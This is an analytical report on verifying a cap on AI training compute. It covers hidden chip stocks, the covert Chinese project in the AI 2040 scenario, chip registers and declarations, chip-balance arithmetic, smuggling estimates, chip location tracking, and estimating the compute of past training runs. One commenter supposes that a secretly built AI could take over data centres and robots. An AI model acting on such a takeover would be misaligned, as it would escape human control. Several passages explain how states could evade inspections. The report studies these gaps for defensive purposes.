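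Hidden chips also wear out. One participant in the same discussion thought that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If chips fail at a steady rate and last five years on average, a hidden stock does about 43 percent as much work over ten years as it would if every chip survived. A party that can't smuggle in replacements has good reason to use its hidden chips early.

If the declared stock of chips doubles every year, a hidden stock of fixed size shrinks to 1/32 of its original size relative to the declared stock after five years. This lowers the risk that one side will use hidden chips to overtake the other, but it helps little against a model that is dangerous regardless of what competitors have, because 10^26 FLOP trains the same model however many chips other people own.

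Whether to let the declared stock grow is therefore disputed. A member of the AI Futures Project argued that 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little strategic advantage while everyone else's compute was growing, but might give it a large one if governments had dismantled the chip industry. The commenter who proposed dismantling it thought that letting the stock grow was more dangerous, because a secretly built AI could take over some of the world's many data centres and robots, whereas without them it would have to build up its own forces in view of everyone. Larsen also cites Tom Davidson's criticism that a large declared stock is "dry tinder", since governments could quickly turn it to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed.

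### The covert project in *AI 2040*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, contains the most detailed public attempt to quantify a hidden stock. In its recommended course, "Plan A", the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than humans in every way. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres both sides can inspect. Under this plan, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of the early 2030s.

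*Plan A* estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Scott Alexander, who wrote that post, also wrote parts of the scenario, though he is not listed as an author. The percentage applies separately to each country's stock at the start of the deal, so the United States could be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were under inspection. Chips made later are controlled separately at the factories. The estimate is based on the size and power use of large data centres and on chip companies' sales records.

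In the LessWrong discussion, the team put the covert Chinese project at about 500,000 H100-equivalents. That would be 0.25 percent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029, or 1.5 percent of a Chinese stock of about 33 million.

With 500,000 hidden chips at 40 percent utilisation, China could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in six days, or one of about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. A hidden stock of this size would make a treaty that capped training at 10^26 FLOP nearly worthless. Inspectors would have to find 99.9 percent of China's chips to bring the hidden stock down to the 32,000 calculated above.

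Yet Alexander reports that the Plan A team expects a covert project to need "somewhere north of a decade" to gain a decisive advantage. A run of 10^26 FLOP follows a known recipe, while building superintelligence requires years of research, including many experiments that also use compute. A member of the team wrote in the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading developers had before the deal, even if the state had prepared competently to divert chips.

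One reader asked why the hidden project should take more than ten years over work that, in the scenario's version without a deal, takes about one. Larsen supplies a figure from which to reconstruct the answer. The team's best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute makes the final acceleration towards superintelligence six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same relation holds for larger cuts, the slowdown for a cut by a factor of $k$ is

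$$S(k) = 6^{\log_{10} k}$$

For $k = 30$ this gives about 14, so one year of work becomes 14 and a project that starts in 2030 finishes around 2044, the date the reader had taken from the scenario. The ends of the interval give slowdowns of about 6 and 22, which would put the finish between 2036 and 2052. The early end falls before the scenario's own date for superintelligence, so the plan's margin depends heavily on an uncertain number. Larsen attributes most of the uncertainty in the slowdown to not knowing how fast software is currently improving. He also says that members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

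The reader's second objection was that Plan A would make all research on AI algorithms public, so a covert project could read everything the legal developers discovered. The team replied that this is one of the main reasons the plan relies on adding chips and tries to slow algorithmic progress. Companies that have to publish their methods gain less from inventing them. But according to a comment in the same discussion, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, accepted on a podcast that most of the slowing would have to come from regulation. If regulation failed to slow progress, the covert project would gain the most, since it has the fewest chips.

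Other critics worry about a sudden breakthrough that would let a modest number of chips produce superintelligence. The team replies that such jumps have been rare at compute levels far below the frontier, and that people have long looked for brain-like designs without success. This is reasonable evidence against a breakthrough in any single year, but weaker evidence against one during a decade in which, according to the scenario, very large numbers of expert-level AI systems are doing research.

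### Would anyone find such a project, or attempt one?

The team puts the chance that a covert project would reach AI better than top human experts by 2040 without being caught at around 10 percent. It gives the deal about a 50 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously degraded by then. On these figures, a hidden stock is a smaller threat to the plan than an open breakdown, though evidence of hidden chips could cause that breakdown.

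The commenter who favoured dismantling the chip industry was less worried about covert projects. This commenter thought it more than 70 percent likely that espionage would expose one and that the other side would then bomb it, and doubted that anyone except the United States and China could hide 100,000 chips. The team agreed that the other side would very likely detect a project of 500,000 chips, but was less sure that it could do so without future tools such as reliable lie detectors.

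None of these probabilities is based on a record of similar cases, because no state is known to have tried to hide a large AI project from inspectors. Nuclear and chemical inspections offer some guidance. Inspectors found signs of nuclear cheating in North Korea within months, while Syria's chemical weapons declaration was still incomplete after ten years. Even with a 70 percent chance of exposure at some point, the exposure could come too late, since 100,000 chips at 40 percent utilisation could complete a dozen runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year.

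Participants also disagreed about whether either power would attempt a covert project. The same commenter argued that governments frightened enough of AI to sign such a deal would also be too frightened to cheat on it. Another participant replied that fear would only make them agree on a lower limit, and that each side could still gain an advantage by secretly going somewhat above whatever limit they set. The first commenter answered that states sometimes keep their word even when cheating would benefit them.

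The reply about incentives is the stronger argument, but it leaves out the cost of being caught. Let $d$ be the chance of detection, $G$ the gain from a successful secret project, and $L$ the loss if the other side finds it. A government that only weighs expected gains will cheat if

$$(1-d)\,G > d\,L$$

With a 70 percent chance of detection, cheating is worthwhile only if the gain from going undetected is more than 2.3 times the loss from being caught. At 90 percent, the gain has to be more than nine times the loss. A government that expects superintelligence to decide who dominates the world might well think the gain is that large, and even good inspections would only weakly deter it. For a company facing a regulator, the gain is mostly commercial, and the loss can include fines, prison for executives and the closure of the business. The same chance of detection should therefore deter a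 company more reliably than a rival state.

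## Taking the opening declaration and counting the chips

Before inspectors can say that something is missing from an opening declaration, negotiators have to settle what belongs on it.

### What the declaration has to contain

For a cap on training compute, the declaration has to cover hardware, past work and models.

| Item | What the party should state |
|---|---|
| Chips | Model, quantity, serial number, seller and date of purchase |
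| Sites | Address, floor plan, power supply, links to other sites |
| Owners and tenants | Legal owner, operator, and everyone who uses the chips |
| Rented compute | Provider, chip type, dates and chip-hours used |
| Past training runs above a threshold | FLOP, dates, site, and the model the run started from |
| Models | Size, total FLOP, and a digital fingerprint of the weights file |
| Custodians of weights | Every person or organisation with a copy, and where it is |
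| Disposals | Chips sold, scrapped or broken, with evidence |

The declaration should list chips by model name, because analysts do not yet agree on how to convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, compares chips by speed with 8-bit numbers, while a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, uses speed with 16-bit numbers.

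Chip owners and the customers who rent from them both have to report. If only owners did, inspectors would know that a cloud company had 20,000 chips but not who had trained models on them. With both lists, inspectors can check the chip-hours each customer reports against the owner's bills. Companies can also rent chips in other countries. Epoch AI notes that US export rules generally let Chinese customers use chips in data centres outside China, subject to checks on the customer and the use. A Chinese declaration that covered only chips in China would omit the ones rented abroad.

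The threshold for declaring past runs should be well below the cap. With a threefold efficiency gain each year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will take about 10^24 in two years, and inspectors may then want to know about older runs of that size. The list would still be short. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which presents MIRI's draft with a commentary, puts the number of models above 10^24 FLOP at between 50 and 100 as of mid-2025. Listing the runs is much easier than proving the compute figures, which requires reconstructing old work from logs and other traces.

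### Two proposals for a chip register

In an appendix to his nuclear study, Baker sketches a system to account for AI chips. States would tell an international organisation the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip, and declare the machines that make them. They could keep data-centre-quality chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction facilities, or in transit between them. Baker sets no minimum quantity or deadline, and leaves open which chips to include. He wanted to show that methods with nuclear precedents could work, and he says the sketch is not a policy suggestion.

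Scher and colleagues do give numbers, which they describe as best guesses. Their treaty is much stricter than the caps discussed so far, since its purpose is to stop anyone building superintelligence. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Its basic unit is the "covered chip cluster", any set of connected or co-located chips with a capacity "greater than 16 H100-equivalents". Article V has these deadlines:

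- "Within 120 days of the Agreement entering into force", each party locates all its covered clusters and moves them into declared facilities.
- In the same 120 days it submits a register with the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them.
- It updates the register "no later than every 90 days".
- It announces any transfer of chips "no less than 14 days before", and the treaty's technical body has to approve the move.

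Large data centres could stay where they are, under their existing owners. Owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to a monitored building and use them remotely. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that a party couldn't write off good chips as scrap.

The register covers only hardware. Scher and colleagues at MIRI count any further training of a model that existed before the agreement as "post-training", which may not exceed 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors would have to know whether a run starts from an old model, but not how much compute went into that model. A cumulative cap, by contrast, depends on accurate figures for past runs. The post-training rule is useful for any agreement that begins with poor records, although it does nothing about training that inspectors never see.

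A register of locations could also serve as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, since chips in a few known places are easier to watch and, in a crisis, to strike. A government that fears an attack may want to leave a site off the register for the same reason. In response to worries about disclosing locations, Baker points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

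### The cut-off date and the smallest cluster

The declaration has to describe what a party held on a particular day. If that is the day the agreement takes effect, parties will know the date months ahead and can sell, scrap or move whatever they would rather not list, much as South Africa melted down its bombs just before its safeguards agreement began. An earlier date, such as the day governments announced the negotiations, would make this harder. Each party would list its holdings on that day and document every sale, transfer and disposal since, though past disposals would stay legal.

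The filing deadline also matters because 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40 percent utilisation can perform about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 120 days, enough for four runs of 10^26 FLOP. The cap would already apply during that time, but inspectors could hardly check it without a register. Scher and colleagues therefore also describe a staged schedule. Authorities would identify clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest by the end of the second year. A few very large sites hold most of the chips, so the early stages would cover most of the stock. Inspectors would go to the major data centres on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips.

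They concede that staging might give states more opportunities to hide chips. The two-year stage also conflicts with Article V, which allows 120 days for all clusters above 16. An agreement could reconcile the two by requiring the complete list within 120 days and giving inspectors two years to check the smallest entries.

The minimum of 16 follows from MIRI's low cap. The draft calculates that 16 H100s working with 8-bit numbers at 50 percent utilisation reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years. A cluster that size cost around $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would own one. A lower minimum would cover more chips but make the search harder. Scher and colleagues expect sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and sites with 10,000 to be probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and think clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find.

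With a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the minimum could be higher, because a hundred H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need almost eight years to reach the cap from scratch. But running a retained trillion-weight model takes only 25 to 30 H100s at two bytes per weight. At one byte per weight it takes 13, which is below even MIRI's minimum, so no practical register will include every machine that could run a retained model.

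Any minimum cluster size also gives people a reason to split up their chips. Someone could keep 30,000 H100s in 2,000 rooms of 15 each, and none of the rooms would contain a covered cluster. MIRI's draft forbids parties to break up clusters to stay below the minimum, and it treats chips in different places as one cluster if they work together on the same job. A simpler safeguard would be a second minimum for the total number of chips one owner holds across all locations.

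### Corrections without penalty

First declarations will contain honest mistakes. A large company may not know that a subsidiary still has a rack of old chips, and a university may never have written down serial numbers. An agreement could let parties add items without penalty for a set period, such as 180 days. Article V of MIRI's draft has no such period, though parties could add items in its regular 90-day updates.

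A correction period makes later omissions easier to interpret. Once it has closed, a party can't so easily explain an unlisted cluster as an oversight. It may also bring in some people who hid chips deliberately. With $d$, $G$ and $L$ again standing for the chance of detection, the gain from hiding and the loss from being caught, a company does better to come forward if the penalty $P$ for owning up satisfies

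$$P < d\,L - (1-d)\,G$$

With a gain of $40 million, a loss of $100 million and a 40 percent chance of discovery, the right-hand side is $16 million. The company would stay silent if the fine for late declaration were $20 million, but would declare under an amnesty. If the chance of discovery were only 25 percent, the right-hand side would be negative and even a full amnesty would fail. An amnesty therefore works only when the search makes discovery seem likely enough, and a state that is confident in its hiding place will ignore it.

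The main argument against amnesty is that parties will exploit it. If they expect forgiveness later, they can leave things out at first, see how good the inspectors are, and correct only what the inspectors are about to find. Iraq did much the same with its biological weapons programme. An open-ended right to correct the declaration would let parties do this without penalty.

The terms can remove much of this problem. The period should happen only once, end on a fixed date, and not protect anything inspectors have already asked about. A party that adds chips to its declaration should have to say who supplied them and what the chips have been used for, since inspectors can trace other buyers through a supplier. Scher and colleagues would reward owners as well as forgive them. Governments could buy undeclared chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who move them to a monitored site, and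 could buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them in secret. The researchers rate such programmes as very useful to domestic authorities for clusters of about 100 chips or fewer.

Smuggled chips are harder to deal with, because a Chinese company that declares Nvidia chips bought in breach of US export controls would give US prosecutors evidence against its suppliers. The US government could promise not to use declarations in export cases. Companies that obeyed the controls would reasonably object that this rewards those that didn't. The promise is probably still worth making, because smuggled chips may be a large part of China's stock, and without it their owners would have a strong reason not to declare them.

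### Checking the chips on the list

Once they have the register, inspectors can choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If a fraction $f$ of the listed chips are missing, a sample of $n$ will include at least one of them with probability

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

For the developer with 40,000 declared chips, 22 checks give inspectors a 90 percent chance of noticing that 4,000 are missing. If only 400 are missing, they need 230 checks. Baker applied the same reasoning to a hypothetical world stock of 2.5 billion chips. For a 90 percent chance of catching a violation involving 100,000 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 58,000 chips a year. For a violation involving 10,000, they would have to examine about 580,000. He estimates that nuclear inspectors examine about 140,000 items a year in physical inventories, so the workload is not absurd.

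An operator asked to show a chip might claim to have shipped it the day before, so Baker suggests a minimum time that a site must hold chips before sending them on. Operators might also carry chips from room to room ahead of the inspectors, who would therefore have to watch the exits. Inspectors should also count everything in the server rooms, in case there are more chips than the register shows.

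To detect chips missing from the register, inspectors need a chip balance, which is an estimate of how many chips should exist, because a sample from the register can only include listed chips.

### The chip balance

For one country, the expected stock $E$ is

$$E = P + I + S - X - F$$

where $P$ is domestic production, $I$ recorded imports, $S$ smuggled imports, $X$ exports, and $F$ the chips that have failed or that their owners have retired. Inspectors subtract the chips they have physically counted, and whatever remains is either an error or an undeclared chip.

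Each step in making a chip limits how many finished chips there can be. A foundry prints many copies of a processor on a silicon wafer, and a fraction of them, called the yield, work. Another plant packages each working processor with stacks of fast memory. Suppose a country's foundry processed 20,000 wafers with room for 60 processors each, and the yield was between 40 and 60 percent. That gives 480,000 to 720,000 working processors. The packaging plant could have handled at most 700,000. Memory suppliers delivered 2.4 million stacks, and each chip needs four, so there can be no more than 600,000 finished chips. Production was therefore between 480,000 and 600,000 chips, or 240,000 to 300,000 H100-equivalents if each chip counts as half an H100.

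The table adds the other lines. All the figures are invented and are given in thousands of H100-equivalents. Each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value.

| Line | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic production | 270 | 240 to 300 |
| Recorded imports | + 800 | 760 to 840 |
| Smuggled imports | + 200 | 100 to 300 |
| Exports | − 50 | 40 to 60 |
| Failures and retirements | − 120 | 70 to 170 |
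| **Expected stock** | **1,100** | **977 to 1,223** |
| Declared | 1,070 | |
| Physically counted | 1,065 | 1,060 to 1,070 |
| **Unexplained gap** | **35** | **−88 to 158** |

The declaration and the count agree within the error of the count, so the declaration looks correct. To get the range for the expected stock, inspectors combine the errors on the separate lines. If these are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined error is

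$$\sqrt{30^2+40^2+100^2+10^2+50^2} \approx 123$$

The best estimate of the gap is 35,000 chips, slightly more than the 32,000 hidden chips that could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. But the error is almost four times the 32,000 chips the inspectors are looking for, so the country could have hidden anywhere from none to 158,000. If the errors have a common cause, such as a wrong conversion rate, they cancel less and the range is wider.

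Even if inspectors knew the smuggling line exactly, the combined error would still be about 72,000. To bring it down to 32,000, they would need to know each of the five lines to within about 14,000, which is less than 2 percent of the imports line.

If the percentage errors stay the same, more chips can be hidden in a larger stock. The error in the example is about 11 percent of the expected stock. In the *AI 2040* scenario, China has about 33 million H100-equivalents when the deal begins, and 11 percent of that is 3.7 million, more than seven times the size of the scenario's covert project. Comparing the declared total with the expected one can expose a large omission, such as a country declaring only half of what it bought, but it can't rule out an omission small enough to fall within the error.

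Inspectors can do better by matching individual chips. If manufacturers hand over the serial number of every chip they sold, inspectors can remove each number that appears in a declaration or on a certificate of destruction. That leaves a list of missing chips, and inspectors can question the last known buyer of each. A smuggled chip would also be on the list, under the name of the foreign company that first bought it.

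A similar comparison has already revealed a gap at Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia could identify about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 amount to some 111,000 H100-equivalents and might be in China, in a warehouse or somewhere else. US authorities are investigating, and Megaspeed says that it complies with export law and will cooperate, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The comparison gave investigators a specific company and shortfall to ask about, which a national total would not have done.

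### How far smuggling distorts the sales records

To estimate how many chips smugglers brought into China by the end of 2025, Epoch AI lists cases from indictments and press investigations, which provide evidence of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that were diverted or have gone missing. Two cases, involving Megaspeed and the American server maker Supermicro, account for almost nine tenths of that total. US prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China, though in the indictment they explicitly claim only that servers worth $510 million arrived. Courts have yet to rule on most of the allegations.

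Some smuggling is never discovered, so Epoch estimated the total in two ways. Both used simulations that repeatedly drew random values for the uncertain quantities.

Epoch estimates diversion by starting with the documented cases, discounting them for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, and scaling up for undetected smuggling. Epoch thinks investigators have detected between 10 and 80 percent of all smuggling, with a median of 25 percent, though a note to the same study gives the range as 10 to 60 percent. This assumption affects the estimate more than any other. If 100,000 chips were diverted in known cases, the total is 125,000 if investigators detected 80 percent of smuggling and a million if they detected 10 percent. The median estimate is about 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

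Epoch based the resale estimate on the market inside China. It multiplied the number of vendors, between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sold, which could be from about 200 to 12,000 a year. It then added a share for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median estimate is about 700,000, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch combined the two estimates by averaging their random draws, giving more weight to diversion. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be roughly a third of China's computing power and about 3 percent of the world's.

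Averaging the two estimates narrowed the interval, which would be justified if they were independent. Several cases appear in both, though, so the real uncertainty is probably larger than the interval suggests. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000, with an interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million. This is only weak confirmation, because the analyst started from an earlier CNAS figure, and Epoch based its resale method on the same CNAS work.

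The interval is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide, about 40 times the 32,000 that inspectors might want to find. A baseline for China that used only legal sales would leave out hundreds of thousands of chips. The same records would give too high a count for countries such as Malaysia, where buyers took delivery of chips that may later have been moved elsewhere. A joint count by all the countries involved would correct some of these errors, since a chip missing from one country's list could turn up on another's. But Epoch's figures imply a world stock of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so even a 1 percent error would be 220,000 H100-equivalents.

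The 98.5 percent detection figure in *AI 2040* rests partly on sales records. If a third of China's chips were smuggled in, that figure looks optimistic unless the owners declare those chips or keep them in data centres large enough for inspectors to find.

### Chips made in China

Chips that a country makes for itself never appear in another country's sales records. Epoch AI's total for the chips China had imported legally or produced by the end of 2025 works out at about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier export rules, accounts for around 220,000. The remaining million or so includes both other legal imports and Chinese-made chips, which the study does not separate.

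Even the origin of a Chinese chip can be unclear. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, Huawei, the largest Chinese designer of AI chips, allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million processors from Taiwan's TSMC. An analyst could count these as Taiwanese output, Chinese production, both or neither. Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two processors, so 2 million processors might mean a million finished chips, or fewer if some are in storage waiting for memory.

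The biggest unknown for chips from Chinese foundries is the yield, and the people who know it work for the companies under inspection. If outsiders can only narrow it to between 30 and 50 percent, the high estimate of output is two thirds larger than the low one. Foreign companies' records of the machines and memory they sold to China would help, because Beijing doesn't control those records. They set an upper limit on production, much as old operating records did for South Africa's pilot plant, but that limit rises with every machine or memory stack that China makes at home.

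Baker proposes putting measuring instruments on chip-making machines and checking everything that leaves the plant. These measures could make the production figure in the balance quite accurate from the day they begin, but they would not reveal how many chips the plant made the year before.

### Tracking chips or looking for data centres

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that inspectors should mainly track chips and their supply chain rather than rely on detecting secret data centres. Hidden data centres may be difficult to find, and better methods of distributed training will let many small ones do the work of a large one. Chips are closer to the activity that an agreement would limit, and few companies make them. MIRI's draft lists some of the bottlenecks in the supply chain. Only ASML makes the most advanced lithography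 machines, two or three firms dominate the supply of fast memory, and two or three TSMC plants probably produce most AI chips. Scher and Thiergart would still watch for data centres, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

In this scheme, inspectors first locate each chip, either at the factory or through a declaration and a visit, and then track it with cameras or on-chip devices. This works well for chips that leave the factory after the agreement begins. But a chip sold in 2023 is long past the stage where only a few companies handle the chips. It has gone through a server maker, a distributor and perhaps several resellers, so locating it depends on its owner declaring it.

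Baker's sketch has the same weakness. He counts at least five layers of defence against chips at undeclared locations: at least two that would catch people making chips secretly or moving them out of declared sites, at least two that would catch people storing or using them elsewhere, and one that relies on human informants. He reasons that a chip at an undeclared location must have been made secretly or have left a declared location. A chip bought and hidden before declarations existed did neither, so the layers covering factories and declared sites would miss it.

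Adding tracking to old chips does not solve this. Scher and Thiergart mention a second processor that inspectors could attach to existing chips, but inspectors would need physical access to the chips to do so. Scher and colleagues suggest putting location tracking into software updates that owners want for other reasons, but accept that owners could choose not to update. They consider the method useful mostly against private evaders and not against a determined state. For the old stock, inspectors must therefore look for buildings, power lines and informants, despite the difficulties that led Scher and Thiergart to prefer chips. The case for chip tracking gets stronger every year as old chips wear out and tracked ones replace them.

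### Location-tracking laws in late 2026

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a signal. A server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply takes $t$ seconds, the chip's distance from the server is at most

$$D = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds puts the chip less than 600 kilometres away, which rules out China. A slow reply proves nothing, since the network may be busy. As Scher and Thiergart warn, someone who extracts the key can also fake the location, because a device in Malaysia could then answer for a chip in Shanghai. Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia H100s, according to Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*.

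In the United States, the main bill is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, Legis1 reports. The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must help show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. It could be a signal of the kind just described, but periodic inspections would also qualify. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that owners could move chips out of sight before inspections held at predictable times. That is a fair objection to any inspection scheme, but the Commerce Department could address it by choosing random dates.

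The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it.

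The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate had put the act into its version of the annual defence bill, along with two others on chip exports, and that the Trump administration had not endorsed any of them. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed people as saying that congressional leaders have since agreed to keep all three in the final bill with minimal changes. Congress still has to pass the bill. Infobae points out that the act would show where chips are but would not allow anyone to switch them off. Foster plans a stricter bill next year under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate.

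Nvidia has announced that some overseas cloud companies will have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies what chips they have and where they are. It covers more than 100,000 processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is probably around 1 percent of the world's AI computing power.

Neither the act nor Nvidia's software would produce an opening declaration. The committee's text applies to chips that move after the rule takes effect, and excludes chips that stay in the United States. A chip that reached a data centre in Johor or Shenzhen in 2024 and has not moved since would need no tracking device.

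## Reconstructing training runs that have already happened

Inspectors need evidence from past training runs to find out what a developer trained and how much compute it used, because even a perfect chip register shows only what the developer could have trained.

### What an unmonitored run leaves behind

The traces of a run differ in how long they last and how easily someone could alter them.

| Evidence | Who usually has it | How long it lasts | How easily someone could alter it |
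|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduler logs | Developer or site operator | Until the operator deletes them | Easily, unless an outsider has a copy |
| Cloud bills | Cloud company and customer | As long as either keeps its accounts | Both companies would have to change them |
| Electricity records | Power supplier and site operator | As long as either keeps its accounts | The supplier's own readings are hard to change |
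| Checkpoints (weights saved during training) | Developer | Often not long, because they fill a lot of storage | Easy to delete, harder to fake |
| Code history | Developer | As long as the project's files survive | Easily, including the dates |
| Staff testimony | Current and former employees | Memories fade and people leave | Employers can coach or threaten witnesses |
| Finished model | Anyone with a copy | As long as one copy survives | A little more training changes every weight |

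The scheduler is the program that assigns jobs to chips. Its logs show which chips each job used and for how long, so they are the most direct record of past compute, but the developer could edit them. A hash, a short code calculated from a file, can reveal edits because changing the file changes the code. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) describes a system that hashes the records of each training run, but notes that this doesn't stop a dishonest operator who controls both a record and its hash. Old logs are much more convincing if an auditor or cloud company received copies or hashes before anyone was discussing inspections.

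Erben and colleagues regard a cloud company's bills as evidence of a large training run if they show that a customer had tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for long enough. The bills don't show what the customer trained, but they do set an upper limit on the compute, since the customer can't have used more chip-hours than it rented.

If the finished model survives, inspectors can count its weights. They can also estimate its training compute from its test performance, but less precisely. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, inspectors who misjudge the age of the developer's methods by two years will get the compute wrong by a factor of nine.

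### Two estimates of the same run

Inspectors can calculate a past run's compute from chip-hours, using the formula $C = N \times t \times p \times u$, or from the size of the model and its training data. For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its weights on every token, the second estimate is

$$C \approx 6 \times W \times D$$

where $W$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens it trained on. The six operations are the two per weight needed to process a token, plus about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of the network for each token, and for those $W$ should include only the weights in use.

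The formula leaves out some operations that depend on the length of the texts, but this rarely changes the estimate much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion weights, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. They also cite earlier research in which the chip-hour and model-size estimates differed by at most a factor of two.

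They suggest that a regulator ask for both estimates and compare them. A difference of more than a factor of ten would be evidence that the developer had broken the rules. The regulator could add a third estimate, based on the energy the run used.

A run from 2026 shows how an honest developer could fail this test. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe training a model with 1.61 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. They used 48 H100s for 27.8 days. From the model and data, an inspector would calculate

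$$6 \times 1.61 \times 10^{9} \times 4 \times 10^{11} \approx 3.9 \times 10^{21}\ \text{FLOP}$$

From the chips, assuming 40 percent utilisation, the same inspector would get

$$48 \times 27.8 \times 86{,}400 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \approx 4.6 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

The second figure is 12 times the first. The run also used 8-bit numbers, which typically about double a chip's peak speed, so an inspector who used that peak would find a 24-fold gap.

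The two estimates differ for an innocent reason. The developers used software that makes every calculation exactly repeatable, and it ran the chips at only about 5 percent of their peak speed. At that utilisation, the chip-hour estimate falls to 5.8 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1.5 times the other estimate. Electricity records would not have revealed the low utilisation, because the chips drew about half their maximum power on average while doing very little useful arithmetic.

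An inspector who didn't know about the software would have to consider several explanations for the extra chip-hours:

| Explanation | Innocent or suspicious | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The chips ran more slowly than assumed | Innocent | Time the old code on the same type of chip |
| Jobs crashed and had to start again | Innocent | Look for restarts in the logs |
| The chips also served customers or ran experiments | Usually innocent | Compare the job logs with customer bills |
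| The developer used more training data than it declared | Suspicious | Repeat parts of the training |
| The developer trained another model in the same period | Suspicious | Search for other checkpoints and question staff |

For OPEN-1B, the first check would be quick and sufficient. Donaghy and colleagues measured a speed of 169,400 tokens per second over 30 training steps, which took about 14 minutes. At that speed, training on 400 billion tokens takes 27.3 days.

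The declared chip-hours can also be too few for the declared model. The developer might have made an honest mistake, such as counting all the weights in a mixture-of-experts model rather than only those active for each token. It might also have done part of the training on undeclared chips, either rented or hidden.

Two estimates that agree are only moderately reassuring. If honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, a developer that used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP could declare 9 × 10^24, just below a cap of 10^25, and the discrepancy would look normal. Comparing estimates is useful for finding large errors but can't settle cases near the limit, where inspectors need to check the training itself.

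### Training transcripts and proof-of-learning

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes that developers keep a training transcript for every run. It has three parts:

- the settings needed to repeat the run, including the seed, a number from which the computer generates all its random choices
- the training data, in the order the model saw it
- checkpoints saved at intervals during the run.

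If the transcript is genuine, inspectors can count the training steps and calculate the FLOP directly. To test whether it is genuine, Shavit starts from proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 to let developers prove they had trained a model themselves. An inspector picks a checkpoint $W_i$, loads it onto a computer, and trains it on the next $k$ batches of data in the transcript. This produces a new set of weights $W'_{i+k}$, which the inspector compares with the next checkpoint that the developer saved:

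$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert < \epsilon$$

The two will rarely match exactly. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, and chips don't always use the same order. The tolerance $\epsilon$ allows for this, but it also lets a cheater make small changes without being detected.

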